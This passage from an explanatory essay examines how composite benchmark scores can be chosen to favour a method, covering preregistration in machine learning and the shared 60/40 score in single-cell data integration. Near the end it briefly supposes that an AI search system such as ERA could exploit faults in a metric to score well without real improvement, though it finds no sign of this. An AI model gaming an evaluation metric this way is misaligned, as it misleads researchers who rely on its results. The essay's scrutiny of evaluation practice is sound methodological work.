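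Asking users still requires someone to choose whom to ask and how to combine the answers. Suppose half the users of methods A and B value a correct answer at 2 cents and the other half at 20 cents. The average is 11 cents, which is above the 8.75 cents at which the two methods tie, so a score built on the average would rank A first for everyone, even though the users who value a correct answer at 2 cents would be better off with B. Publishing a separate ranking for each group would serve both.

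All of these approaches involve some choice. Even for a plain table, the authors decide which components to measure. But readers can judge whether a $10 budget or a value of 20 cents per answer fits their situation much more easily than they can judge a penalty of 5. If the paper also gives the components, readers can substitute their own figure.

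## Would registering the score in advance help?

Registering a score in advance can stop authors from choosing it after they see the results, but they can still choose one that suits their method. In the earlier example of six equally good methods, registering one score would cut the developers' chance of reporting a first place from 52% back to 17%. But suppose the developers of method B care mostly about cost and register an accuracy weight of 5 before they test anything. B then beats A, just as it would have without registration.

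Researchers usually preregister a study by uploading their plan to a site such as AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework, which records the date. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, stress that researchers may still change the plan if they report the changes and give reasons. (NLP is natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language.)

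A registered report adds peer review before the experiments. Reviewers judge the question and the methods, and if they accept the plan, the journal or conference publishes the paper whatever the result. Psychologists adopted the format to counter publication bias, and *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) recommends it for machine learning too. Reviewers of a method paper could object to an accuracy weight of 5 before anyone knew which method it favoured. The paper would also appear if the new method lost, so new methods would no longer look better just because authors publish only the methods that win.

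### What the registration would have to contain

A plan to "rank the methods by AES" would leave a lot open. Li and colleagues changed both the penalty for lost accuracy and the reference model, and still called the result AES. For the invented methods A and B, a complete registration might look like this:

| What to fix | Example | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Share of 1,000 listed questions answered correctly; price of all tokens at a stated rate | Dropping a component on which the method does badly |
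| Formula | (weight × % change in accuracy) + % saving in cost | Switching to a product or a harmonic mean |
| Weights | 5 for accuracy, because a correct answer is worth about 6 cents to the intended users | Moving the weight past the swap point |
| Normalization endpoints | Zero is the result of the unmodified model, identified by name and version | Letting a weak baseline stretch the scale |
| Baselines | Method A and the unmodified model, with as many settings tried for A as for B | Leaving out a strong rival |
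| Failed runs | An answer cut off at 8,000 tokens is wrong, and its tokens still cost money | Ignoring unfinished answers |
| Winning margin | The 95% interval for the lead must exclude zero | Calling a tie a win |

The winning margin can matter as much as the weights. With an accuracy weight of 5, B scores 25 and A scores 5. If each method answered its own random sample of 1,000 questions, the 8-point difference in accuracy would be uncertain by about 3.5 points either way. One point of accuracy is 1.25% of the reference model's 80%, so with a weight of 5 it moves the score by 6.25 points. B's lead of 20 therefore has an interval of roughly −2 to 42, which is a tie under the registered rule. Testing both methods on the same questions would usually narrow the interval.

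### Trials in machine learning

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, hosted a workshop in 2020 to try out registered reports. The workshop's proposal, NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment*, attributed a lack of published negative results to the pressure to "beat the state of the art". Authors submitted papers without results, reviewers judged the experimental plans, and the accepted authors then ran their experiments. The proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contain 23 papers with results. Some introduce new methods, such as SFTrack++ for following objects in video, so the format can work for the kind of paper that usually comes with an author-made score.

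The workshop ran again in 2021 and accepted ten proposals. According to *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, the workshop's guide, authors had to submit plans in September 2021 and results by early May 2022. The second review checked only whether they had made a good-faith attempt at the planned experiments. In NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop*, the organisers called the 2020 edition a successful pilot and mentioned requests to repeat it. Those requests show interest, but they don't show whether the registered papers were more reliable than ordinary ones. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that such initiatives attracted few submissions compared with the main conferences, and that AI conferences and journals still don't require preregistration.

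*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a lighter procedure that needs no reviewers. Before training, researchers fill in a form with the research question, data, metrics and baselines. Before testing, they fill in a second form that describes the finished model, states whether they have already looked at the test data, and lists any changes to the first form. If A's developers raised the accuracy weight from 5 to 10 during training, the second form would show it.

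The choice of metric can change how good a result looks. In an example from Hofman and colleagues, a model can predict with almost 100% accuracy whether a social media post will get at least 10 reposts, because few posts do. A model that predicts the number of reposts from the same data explains only about 35% of the variation.

They tried the forms on six doctoral students, who had a 90-minute session to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several students had to be reminded to commit to one plan instead of listing options. Some named a metric but forgot to say whether they would average it over the classes. One student registered a way of filling in missing answers and kept to it even after deciding that another was better.

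Hofman and colleagues asked six students what they would do after a disappointing test result. Three said they would respect the plan, and the other three described steps that involved going back to the test data. One student also objected that the best metric is hard to identify in advance, and that researchers might find a better one later. That can happen, but if the authors find a new metric after seeing the results, readers can't easily tell whether it is better or just makes the results look better.

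The trial had six students and no comparison group, so it can't show that the forms make results more accurate. Hofman and colleagues also left out the question about baselines. The trial does suggest that people need practice before they can write a plan precise enough to commit them to a score.

Some biomedical image competitions already have a similar requirement. MICCAI, a large annual conference on medical image computing, asks competition organisers to submit a structured design that includes the ranking method and the treatment of missing results. It publishes the accepted designs online before the competitions, and organisers have to record later changes. This addresses a problem that Maier-Hein and colleagues found in the 2015 competitions, where most organisers didn't report how they handled missing results.

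Publishing the score early also gives every team in a competition the same target. In a method paper, the baselines usually exist before the score does, so only the new method can be designed with the score in mind.

### Registrations in 2026

Researchers can rerun a released language model as often as they like, so they may know the results before they register. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest registering the whole experiment and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

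Thomas and colleagues tested this on two questions with known answers. One was what share of peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be zero because the reviews predate public language models. The other was how often people eat fewer calories on the second of two consecutive days, which is about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings, and counted a combination as a successful "hack" if its estimate was at least 3 percentage points too high.

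On March 25, 2026, the researchers registered the data, the 11 combinations, the treatment of invalid outputs, the thresholds and the rules for choosing future models. Grok 4.20 was the first suitable model to come out, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on it. Across 20 models, 14 of which were released before the registration, 73.9% of the hacks on the peer-review question and 72.7% of those on the calorie question failed on the next model.

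Luck may explain much of the calorie result. If models answered the 100 calorie comparisons at random, each would reach the 53% threshold about 31% of the time, so about 69% of hacks would fail on the next model anyway. The protocol would still be useful, because filtering out lucky results is one reason to register.

Researchers who work on shortening models' reasoning could do the same with a composite score. They could register the formula, weights and baselines, then train all the methods on the next suitable open model. They couldn't calculate the swap weight for a model that doesn't exist yet. But a method designed to save tokens will probably do so on the next model too, so its developers could still guess which weights would favour it.

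Lu (2026), in *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, put predictions in a public git repository, which keeps a history of changes, before running four pilot experiments. The pilots tested whether ideas from physics could help compress language models. To pass, a result had to exceed the noise in the baseline by three standard deviations across at least three random seeds. Three pilots failed and the fourth had mixed results. In one pilot, Lu had predicted a correlation of at least 0.65 between how rare a token is and how much storage it needs, and found 0.016.

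Lu also designed a program to block publication if the registration was missing or too late, but found no evidence that anyone had connected it. Lu describes the timestamp as a record that does not block publication. Registration also did not prevent a mistake in the data. One check passed in the published version with a correlation of 0.52, but the correlation fell to 0.05 after Lu excluded filler tokens that should not have been counted.

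In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) registered an audit of evaluation rules. They kept the models' predictions fixed and changed only the rules for scoring them, such as the version of the correct answers or the threshold for accepting a prediction. The order of two systems flipped in 13 of 57 checks. Ten of the flips came from switching between a fixed threshold and the systems' own thresholds, so they are closer to one finding than to ten.

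They froze the plan on October 3, 2026, and logged 147 dated amendments. They label the flip checks exploratory and acknowledge that some of the data in their confirmatory analysis existed before the freeze. They also propose their own score, which combines a comparison's results under several evaluation rules and declares a tie when the rules disagree. After the freeze, they introduced this score and chose the margin for judging it as good as the best single rule. A reader who sees "registered" in the title therefore still has to check which parts the registration covers.

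### Who vouches for the date?

The three studies also differ in how they recorded the date. Thomas and colleagues used AsPredicted, an independent service that adds its own timestamp. Git takes the date of a change from the author's computer, and the author can alter that date. A public hosting service or another person's copy can provide independent evidence of when the files appeared.

Lu and colleagues report a local time and a hash, which is a short code computed from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, so a matching hash shows that the file has not changed. The hash proves the date only if someone outside the team received it at the time.

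Even an independent timestamp doesn't prove that the experiments were run after registration. Van Miltenburg and colleagues point out that dishonest researchers could register a study they have already run, or register several versions of it. AsPredicted lets researchers keep a plan private until they choose to release it. A team could therefore register four scores privately and reveal only the most favourable, which would bring its chance of ranking first back up to as much as 52%. Registering a plan to test a model that hasn't been released yet makes it much harder to run the study first, because the model's release date is public, but it doesn't prevent multiple registrations.

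### Objections to registration

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) is a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny and Socart. Socart objects that researchers can explore the data first and register only the hypotheses that look promising. Zeny suggests registering before collecting the data. Socart answers that this would allow only one registered study per dataset, and few NLP papers introduce a new dataset. Zeny thinks more new test data would be good because the field relies too heavily on a few benchmarks.

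Pilot runs are an even bigger problem for composite scores. The accuracies and token counts of many baselines on common benchmarks are already published, so after one pilot run of a new method, its developers can calculate the swap weight against each of them. If they registered the score the next day, the registration would still look proper. New questions or a new base model would make the calculation less certain, but the developers would have to run every baseline again.

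Another worry is that registration would discourage open-ended research. Søgaard and colleagues imagine two researchers, Ann and Bob, who both expect one technique to beat its rivals and find on three datasets that a rival is better. Ann reports that the rival won, as if she had expected it. Bob keeps looking for datasets until he finds three on which his favourite wins. Bob's paper is more misleading, and a system that punishes any change of plan might encourage people to behave like him. Søgaard and colleagues therefore want to let authors relabel a registered study as exploratory. By the same logic, if a method loses on its registered score and wins on another, its authors should report both scores and say which came later.

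The hardest objection to answer is that authors can register a favourable score from the start. O1-Pruner's training reward resembles AES, so registering AES the day before the final test would probably have changed nothing. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can register a metric that poorly predicts success in real use. Reviewers of a registered report could challenge such a score, but only if they recognised the problem. Authors could also register a range of weights and promise to report which method wins at each.

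A borrowed score still needs to be registered. Wei and colleagues could have borrowed a penalty of 5 instead of 10, and LEAD would then have lost three of its four first places. There is no sign that they chose 10 for that reason, but a dated plan would have let readers check.

### Can authors confirm that their own method works?

*On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) argues that the first evaluation of a method by its creators can rarely be confirmatory, even if they register it in advance. The paper defines confirmatory research as a rigorous test, often with new data, of a precise hypothesis that the researchers stated beforehand. Exploratory research looks for patterns and produces such hypotheses. Both are necessary, but an exploratory result needs further testing before people rely on it.

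They first argue that before anyone has tested a method, its creators usually don't know enough to predict where it will win and by how much, so they can't work out how many datasets they need. Registering a justified margin is much harder than registering "B will beat A".

A method's creators also know it better than the baselines and probably prefer it, which can influence the design, the analysis and the writing without their noticing. Fixing a plan in advance doesn't remove the influence on the design.

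Finally, information leaks from a method's development into its evaluation. The creators may have used the same datasets in early experiments, in which case they are testing the method on data that shaped it. Even if they haven't, they may know the datasets' characteristics or how other methods performed on them.

Lange and colleagues conclude that readers should treat such evaluations as provisional. They allow for exceptions, such as a secondary question in the same paper about existing methods. They also surveyed 115 articles from two biostatistics journals in 2023 and found that 106 evaluated a method proposed in the same article. Only one article stated its hypotheses explicitly. Most articles used only simulated data, so these figures may not apply to machine learning, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

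A pilot study can provide what is needed to plan a proper test, and new data or a new base model can reduce the leakage. The creators' preference for their own method is harder to deal with. Lange and colleagues suggest hiding the names of the methods from the people who evaluate them, and working with researchers who know the rival methods well. For a composite score, the authors could also ask intended users to set the value of a correct answer without showing them any results.

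Even neutral researchers find it hard to plan everything. Lange and colleagues discuss the cancer survival benchmark that Nießl and colleagues later used to produce 288 rankings. Its authors fixed much of the design in advance to make the comparison as neutral as possible, but still had to make some choices along the way. Lange and colleagues therefore treat exploration and confirmation as two ends of a scale, and place this benchmark between them.

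In medicine, researchers run large confirmatory trials only after smaller studies have shown what to test. A paper that introduces a method could serve as the smaller study, and its score and weights could be the plan for the next one. Luo and colleagues published their weights of 1, 3 and 5 in January 2025, so another team could now register them unchanged and test O1-Pruner and competing methods on a model that comes out next year.

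## Would one score shared by a whole field help?

A shared score would remove most of an author's freedom to choose a favourable one. In the earlier example, fixing the components, normalization, weights and formula would reduce the 432 ways to compute a ranking to 12, because authors could still choose the datasets, the baselines and the treatment of failed runs. But the whole field would inherit the weights and mistakes of the people who designed the score. One example is the score that biologists who merge gene data from different laboratories have had since 2021.

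### Mixing laboratories without mixing cell types

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures which genes are active in individual cells. Biologists often want to combine data from many laboratories, but the laboratories use different machines, chemicals and procedures, which create technical differences, called batch effects, in the data. Integration methods are meant to remove these effects.

A method that removes too little of the variation between laboratories leaves the cells grouped by laboratory, and one that removes too much merges cells that are different. For example, the cells that line blood vessels in the lung do different jobs in the airways and in the tissue where gas is exchanged. In *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics*, Luecken, Büttner and colleagues (2021) found that the methods Seurat v3 and BBKNN merged the two groups, while Scanorama kept them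 apart.

Which result is better depends on the purpose. Luecken and colleagues recommend Scanorama for finding rare cell types, and BBKNN or Seurat v3 for a broad overview of data with strong batch effects. They also point out that a difference between species or tissues can count as either biology or a batch effect.

### The 60/40 score

Luecken and colleagues compared 16 methods on 13 tasks using up to 14 measurements. Nine of these measure how much biology a method preserves, and five measure how well it removes batch effects. The overall score is:

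score = 0.6 × biology + 0.4 × batch removal

Each half is the average of its measurements, which are min-max scaled within the task to give them equal weight and equal power to separate methods. Luecken and colleagues also tried z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations each result is from the average, and got similar rankings, with a rank correlation above 0.96 on every task.

They give no reason for choosing weights of 0.6 for biology and 0.4 for batch removal. With these weights, a gain of 0.02 in biology makes up for a loss of 0.03 in batch removal. Fixing the weights does keep the balance between the two parts the same for every method, including those that produce only a network of similar cells, for which fewer of the measurements can be computed.

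One of the paper's authors had developed two of the 16 methods, scGen and trVAE, but the score doesn't seem to have been built to favour them. trVAE did poorly. scGen's output ranked first more often than any other, but scGen couldn't finish the largest task within the four-day limit. The paper's rule for failed runs gave it the same rank on that task as unintegrated data, which lowered its overall place.

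### What later papers kept and what they changed

Later papers mostly kept a weighted sum of biology and batch removal, but many changed something else. In *MASI enables fast model-free standardization and integration of single-cell transcriptomics data*, Xu, Kramann and colleagues (2023) ranked their own method, MASI, with weights of 0.7 for biology and 0.3 for batch mixing. They describe this as similar to the earlier score and explain that preserving biology matters more. That reason supports any biology weight above 0.5, so it doesn't explain the move from 0.6 to 0.7.

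They also scored how well methods label cells by type, with a weight of 0.7 on macro F1 (the F-measure averaged over cell types) and 0.3 on accuracy. The methods had similar accuracy, but MASI had consistently higher macro F1, so the larger weight went to the component on which MASI stood out. Xu and colleagues have a good argument for this weighting, since macro F1 counts rare cell types as much as common ones. It isn't clear how much the weights mattered, because the results section describes simply adding the scores together.

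In *Semi-supervised integration of single-cell transcriptomics data* (2024), Andreatta, Hérault and colleagues introduced a new version of their method STACAS that can use known cell types, and a new measurement, CiLISI. They had found a fault in an existing measurement, iLISI, which estimates how many batches are represented among each cell's neighbours. In simulated data with three batches and two cell types, iLISI was about 1.75 when there were no batch effects, and about 2.75 when the difference between the cell types was missing too. A method could therefore raise its iLISI by removing real differences between cell types. CiLISI avoids this by measuring mixing separately within each cell type.

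Andreatta and colleagues then ranked the methods by two scores. The first gives 60% of the weight to CiLISI, which measures batch mixing, and 40% to a measure of how well cell types stay separate. They attribute this procedure to Luecken and colleagues, but the original gives batch mixing the smaller weight, so they may have made a mistake in describing it. The second score uses a broad set of measurements with the original weights.

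The new version of STACAS ranked first on both scores, so its win didn't depend on its developers' own measurement. The rank of the rival method scANVI depended much more on which score was used. It ranked eighth or ninth on the first score but second on the other.

*SCITUNA* (2025) introduces a method of the same name. Its printed results match the 60/40 weights, but *SCITUNA* adds an overcorrection component to the score. On pairs of batches from lung data, SCITUNA scores 0.694 and Scanorama 0.662. SCITUNA is ahead on both parts of the score, so changing the weights wouldn't reverse the order. Leaving out the new component would barely change the lead.

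*A benchmark of semi-supervised scRNA-seq integration methods in real-world scenarios* (Shen, He and Guan, 2026) kept the weights but averaged the raw measurements instead of min-max scaling them first. This can greatly change a component's influence. For example, cLISI, one of the biology measurements, is 0.967 for SCITUNA and 0.963 for Scanorama. This difference hardly matters in a raw average, but min-max scaling would turn it into 1 against 0 in a table with only those two methods.

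Two of the three authors had also helped develop scCRAFT, the strongest method in their comparison that doesn't use cell-type labels. They count the true positive rate as a measure of batch removal, although they acknowledge that it also reflects biology, and for this they cite the paper that introduced scCRAFT. However, another group's method, scDREAMER, beat scCRAFT by about 7% on average when it had perfect labels. Shen and colleagues recommend scDREAMER for that case and scCRAFT when the labels are unreliable.

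STACAS did less well in this benchmark than in its own paper. Even with perfect labels, it scored below scCRAFT on both biology and batch removal. The benchmark used the same weights as one of the STACAS paper's two rankings, but different datasets, measurements and competing methods. Using the same weights therefore didn't produce the same top method in both papers.

Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A harmonized single-cell RNA-seq atlas of human localized and metastatic prostate cancers*, used the score to choose a method for their own data, 754,000 cells from 17 studies. They kept both the 60/40 weights and min-max scaling. They compared six options, including no integration, and none was a new method of their own. The top scores were 0.74 for scANVI and 0.69 for Harmony.

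Using a shared score is sensible here, but min-max scaling is riskier than in the original study, which tested up to 68 combinations of method and preprocessing on each task. With only six rows, dropping one can easily change the minimum or maximum that sets the scale. Cho and colleagues also publish the raw measurements, so readers can check.

The scores also favour scANVI for a reason unrelated to the weights. scANVI uses cell-type labels to integrate the data, and the biology measurements then check whether cells with the same label are close together. Andreatta and colleagues warn that using the same labels for both purposes inflates the results. In their comparison, they removed 15% of the labels and shuffled 20% of the rest before giving them to the methods. Cho and colleagues don't mention doing this.

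| Source | Weight on biology | Weight on batch removal | Scaling of the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luecken and colleagues | 0.6 | 0.4 | Min-max |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.7 | 0.3 | Fixed formulas |
| Andreatta and colleagues, two measurements | 0.4 | 0.6 | As in the original, by their description |
| Andreatta and colleagues, broad set | 0.6 | 0.4 | As in the original, by their description |
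| Shen and colleagues | 0.6 | 0.4 | None |
| Cho and colleagues | 0.6 | 0.4 | Min-max |

Later work has kept the 60/40 split more than any other part of the score, although it is the part with no stated reason. AES spread in a similar way, with later authors keeping its name but changing its penalty and reference model.

### Faults in a shared component

When many papers use the same score, a fault in one of its components affects all of them. Three of the 14 original measurements are based on the silhouette, which compares a cell's average distance from its own group with its average distance from the nearest other group. In *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking* (2025), Rautenstrauch and Ohler show that silhouette measures can't reliably assess either batch removal or the preservation of biology, because single-cell data usually violate their assumptions.

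For example, suppose a method perfectly mixes the cells from laboratories 1 and 2, and those from laboratories 3 and 4, but leaves the two pairs far apart. Every cell is then about as close to cells from the nearest other laboratory as to cells from its own, so the silhouette for batch mixing is almost perfect even though the method has failed to merge the data.

With all 14 measurements, the silhouettes have 21% of the total weight in the original score (two of the nine biology measurements and one of the five for batch removal). They make up 40% of the later two-measurement score in the STACAS paper and 70% of MASI's integration score. These simplified versions of the shared score therefore depend more on a component that later turned out to be unreliable.

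There has been some response in scib-metrics, a software package that many researchers use to compute the score. Its documentation now cites Rautenstrauch and Ohler, as well as Myradov, Houdjedj and colleagues (2026), who argue in *A Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Batch Integration Metrics and sBEE* that existing measurements capture only part of the quality of an integration, and propose a new measurement. The version of the package that Cho and colleagues used has a measurement called BRAS in place of the original score's silhouette for batch mixing.

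The prostate study keeps the silhouette for cell types, but its weight rises from 6.7% of the total to 12%, because it is one of five biology measurements instead of the original nine. Removing other biology measurements has this effect automatically, so nobody needs to have decided that the silhouette deserved more weight.

### Open Problems and its control methods

A shared formula doesn't give comparable numbers if each paper applies it to different data. The organisers of Open Problems' *batch integration* benchmark try to solve this by standardising much more than the formula. They note that earlier benchmarks used different metrics, datasets and versions of the methods, and describe theirs as "living", meaning it can keep changing with the field.

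The benchmark avoids the rank reversals of min-max scaling by using control methods to set the ends of each scale. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2026) explain the calculation in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*:

scaled value = (value − lowest control) ÷ (highest control − lowest control)

Values below 0 become 0, and values above 1 become 1. One of the seven controls arranges the cells by their true type, with a little random noise, to show the best possible performance, and another does no integration.

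If the controls range from 0.2 to 0.8 on some measurement, a method that gets 0.5 has a scaled value of 0.5, whatever the other entries get.

The choice of controls still affects the weights. If the lowest control in this example scored 0.4 instead of 0.2, the range would shrink from 0.6 to 0.4, and every 0.01 on the measurement would count 1.5 times as much. But the organisers make this choice once for everybody, and researchers who propose a new method can't change it by dropping a baseline.

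Open Problems also drops the 60/40 split. Its overall score is the plain average of 78 results, from 13 measurements on each of six datasets, and a measurement that can't be computed counts as 0. The balance between biology and batch removal therefore depends on how many measurements of each kind the organisers include. A plain average of the original 14 measurements would have given biology 64% of the weight, close to 60%. Adding two more batch-removal measurements would have lowered that to 56%.

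Luecken is also the first author of the 2025 paper on Open Problems, but the two scores use different formulas. In the 2021 study, Scanorama, scANVI and scVI did best on real gene-expression data. Aygün and colleagues, who leave out scANVI because it uses the cell-type labels, report that the best published method on the Open Problems leaderboard was ComBat, which dates from 2007. The datasets and software versions also differ, so the change in scoring isn't necessarily the cause of the different results.

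### When a program searches for a higher score

A fixed public score also gives developers a target to optimise, and AI can now optimise it very quickly. Aygün and colleagues, most of them at Google, built Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a system that writes scientific software to maximise a given score. A language model writes a program, and the system runs and scores it. The system then picks one of the programs written so far, favouring those with high scores but also trying less explored ones, and prompts the model to improve it.

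For the integration task, each search produced 500 programs and took about seven hours. The model's instructions included the code for the measurements. To avoid fitting the programs to the test data, the team ran the searches on a separate dataset and then tested each search's best program on the six Open Problems datasets.

They tested 87 methods that ERA had produced in this way, and 40 of them beat every published method on the leaderboard. The instructions for some searches described existing methods, and ERA's version beat the original in eight of nine cases. The originals still did worse after the team tuned their settings, so ERA's gains didn't come only from tuning.

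The best program, a version of BBKNN, scored 14% higher than ComBat. BBKNN looks for each cell's nearest neighbours in every batch. ERA's version first used ComBat to remove broad differences between batches, then looked for neighbours in the corrected data. To check this idea, the team added the ComBat step to the published BBKNN, and it improved too.

This is a good argument for shared scores. Combining the two methods makes sense biologically, and ERA found the combination because it had a clear target. Showing that the result was an improvement would also have been much harder without an agreed score.

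But the test used new data with the same kind of measurements. If a measurement gives high scores for something other than good integration, as the silhouette does in the example with four laboratories, a search can find programs that score well because of that fault, and they will score well on the final test too. There is no sign that this explains ERA's gains. Experts who read the programs found that nearly all followed the algorithms they were supposed to use. A stronger test would also score the winning programs on measurements the search did not use.

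Such faults matter more when the search is this large. It went through at least 43,500 programs to produce the 87 methods, while the leaderboard had fewer than 20 published methods. A search through thousands of programs is much more likely to find a loophole in the score than a human team that tries a few ideas.

Elaborate search may not be necessary. When the team repeated the task with newer models, the best of 128 separate attempts by GPT-5 scored 0.674 on the development data, higher than the 0.655 from ERA's search with the same model. The highest score from any model was 0.677. Repeated runs normally differ by about 0.01, so the 0.019 gap between the two GPT-5 scores means more than the 0.003 gap between 0.674 and the highest score.

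A high place on the leaderboard can now reflect a better idea, more searching or both. ComBat was developed many years before the benchmark existed, so its developers couldn't have designed it to score well there. A fair comparison of ideas would use a similar amount of search for each one, which is roughly what Aygün and colleagues did when they ran ERA on descriptions of nine existing methods.

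### Who should set the score, and who should change it?

The single-cell score has been useful because it let Cho and colleagues choose a method without inventing a formula, and let readers of the STACAS paper see how its method did on someone else's measurements. But a standard works best for the parts of a score that have a right answer, such as whether a measurement detects unmixed batches. No group of experts can find one right weight for biology, because people looking for rare cells need a different weight from people who want a broad overview.

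A field could agree on the measurements, the endpoints of each scale, the datasets and the treatment of failed runs, and publish a ranking for each common purpose. For single-cell data, one ranking might use weights suited to finding rare cells, and another might use weights suited to broad overviews. The people who use the methods for each purpose should have the main say in its weights. Authors could choose which purpose their method serves, but they couldn't set their own weights for it.

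Deciding who should maintain the measurements is harder, because the people who understand them best often develop methods too, as both Luecken and colleagues and Shen and colleagues did. Excluding all of them would waste a lot of expertise. A more practical group would include people who develop competing methods and people who only use methods, and its members would declare which entries are theirs.

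They would also need to test the measurements themselves. Andreatta and colleagues set a good example with their simulations. They knew in advance which data had lost their biological signal, so they could see that iLISI gave those data the highest value. A measurement that fails a test like this should be left out of the standard, or removed if it is already there.

Revisions make old and new results harder to compare, so each version of the score needs a number and a date. The organisers of GIFT-Eval, a forecasting benchmark on which Aygün and colleagues also tested ERA, corrected its scoring and datasets in July 2025. In August they redefined one category because many models had seen test data in training. Aygün and colleagues had already run their experiments, so they compared ERA only with the leaderboard as it stood on May 18. When organisers change a score, they should recompute the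 old entries and publish both the old and new rankings, so that readers can tell whether a method's rank changed because a rival did better or because the formula changed.

Researchers who shorten models' reasoning could set up something similar. The unmodified model and the same model answering without reasoning would be natural controls, and a fixed set of problems would make the token counts comparable. The researchers would still need at least two sets of score weights, for example one for cheap customer service and one for medical questions.

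A standard score needn't stop authors from proposing their own. CiLISI came from the developers of a competing method, and it corrected a real fault. Authors who propose a new score can also report the shared one, as Andreatta and colleagues did. Because they published both, readers can see that scANVI's rank depends on which score is used and STACAS's doesn't.
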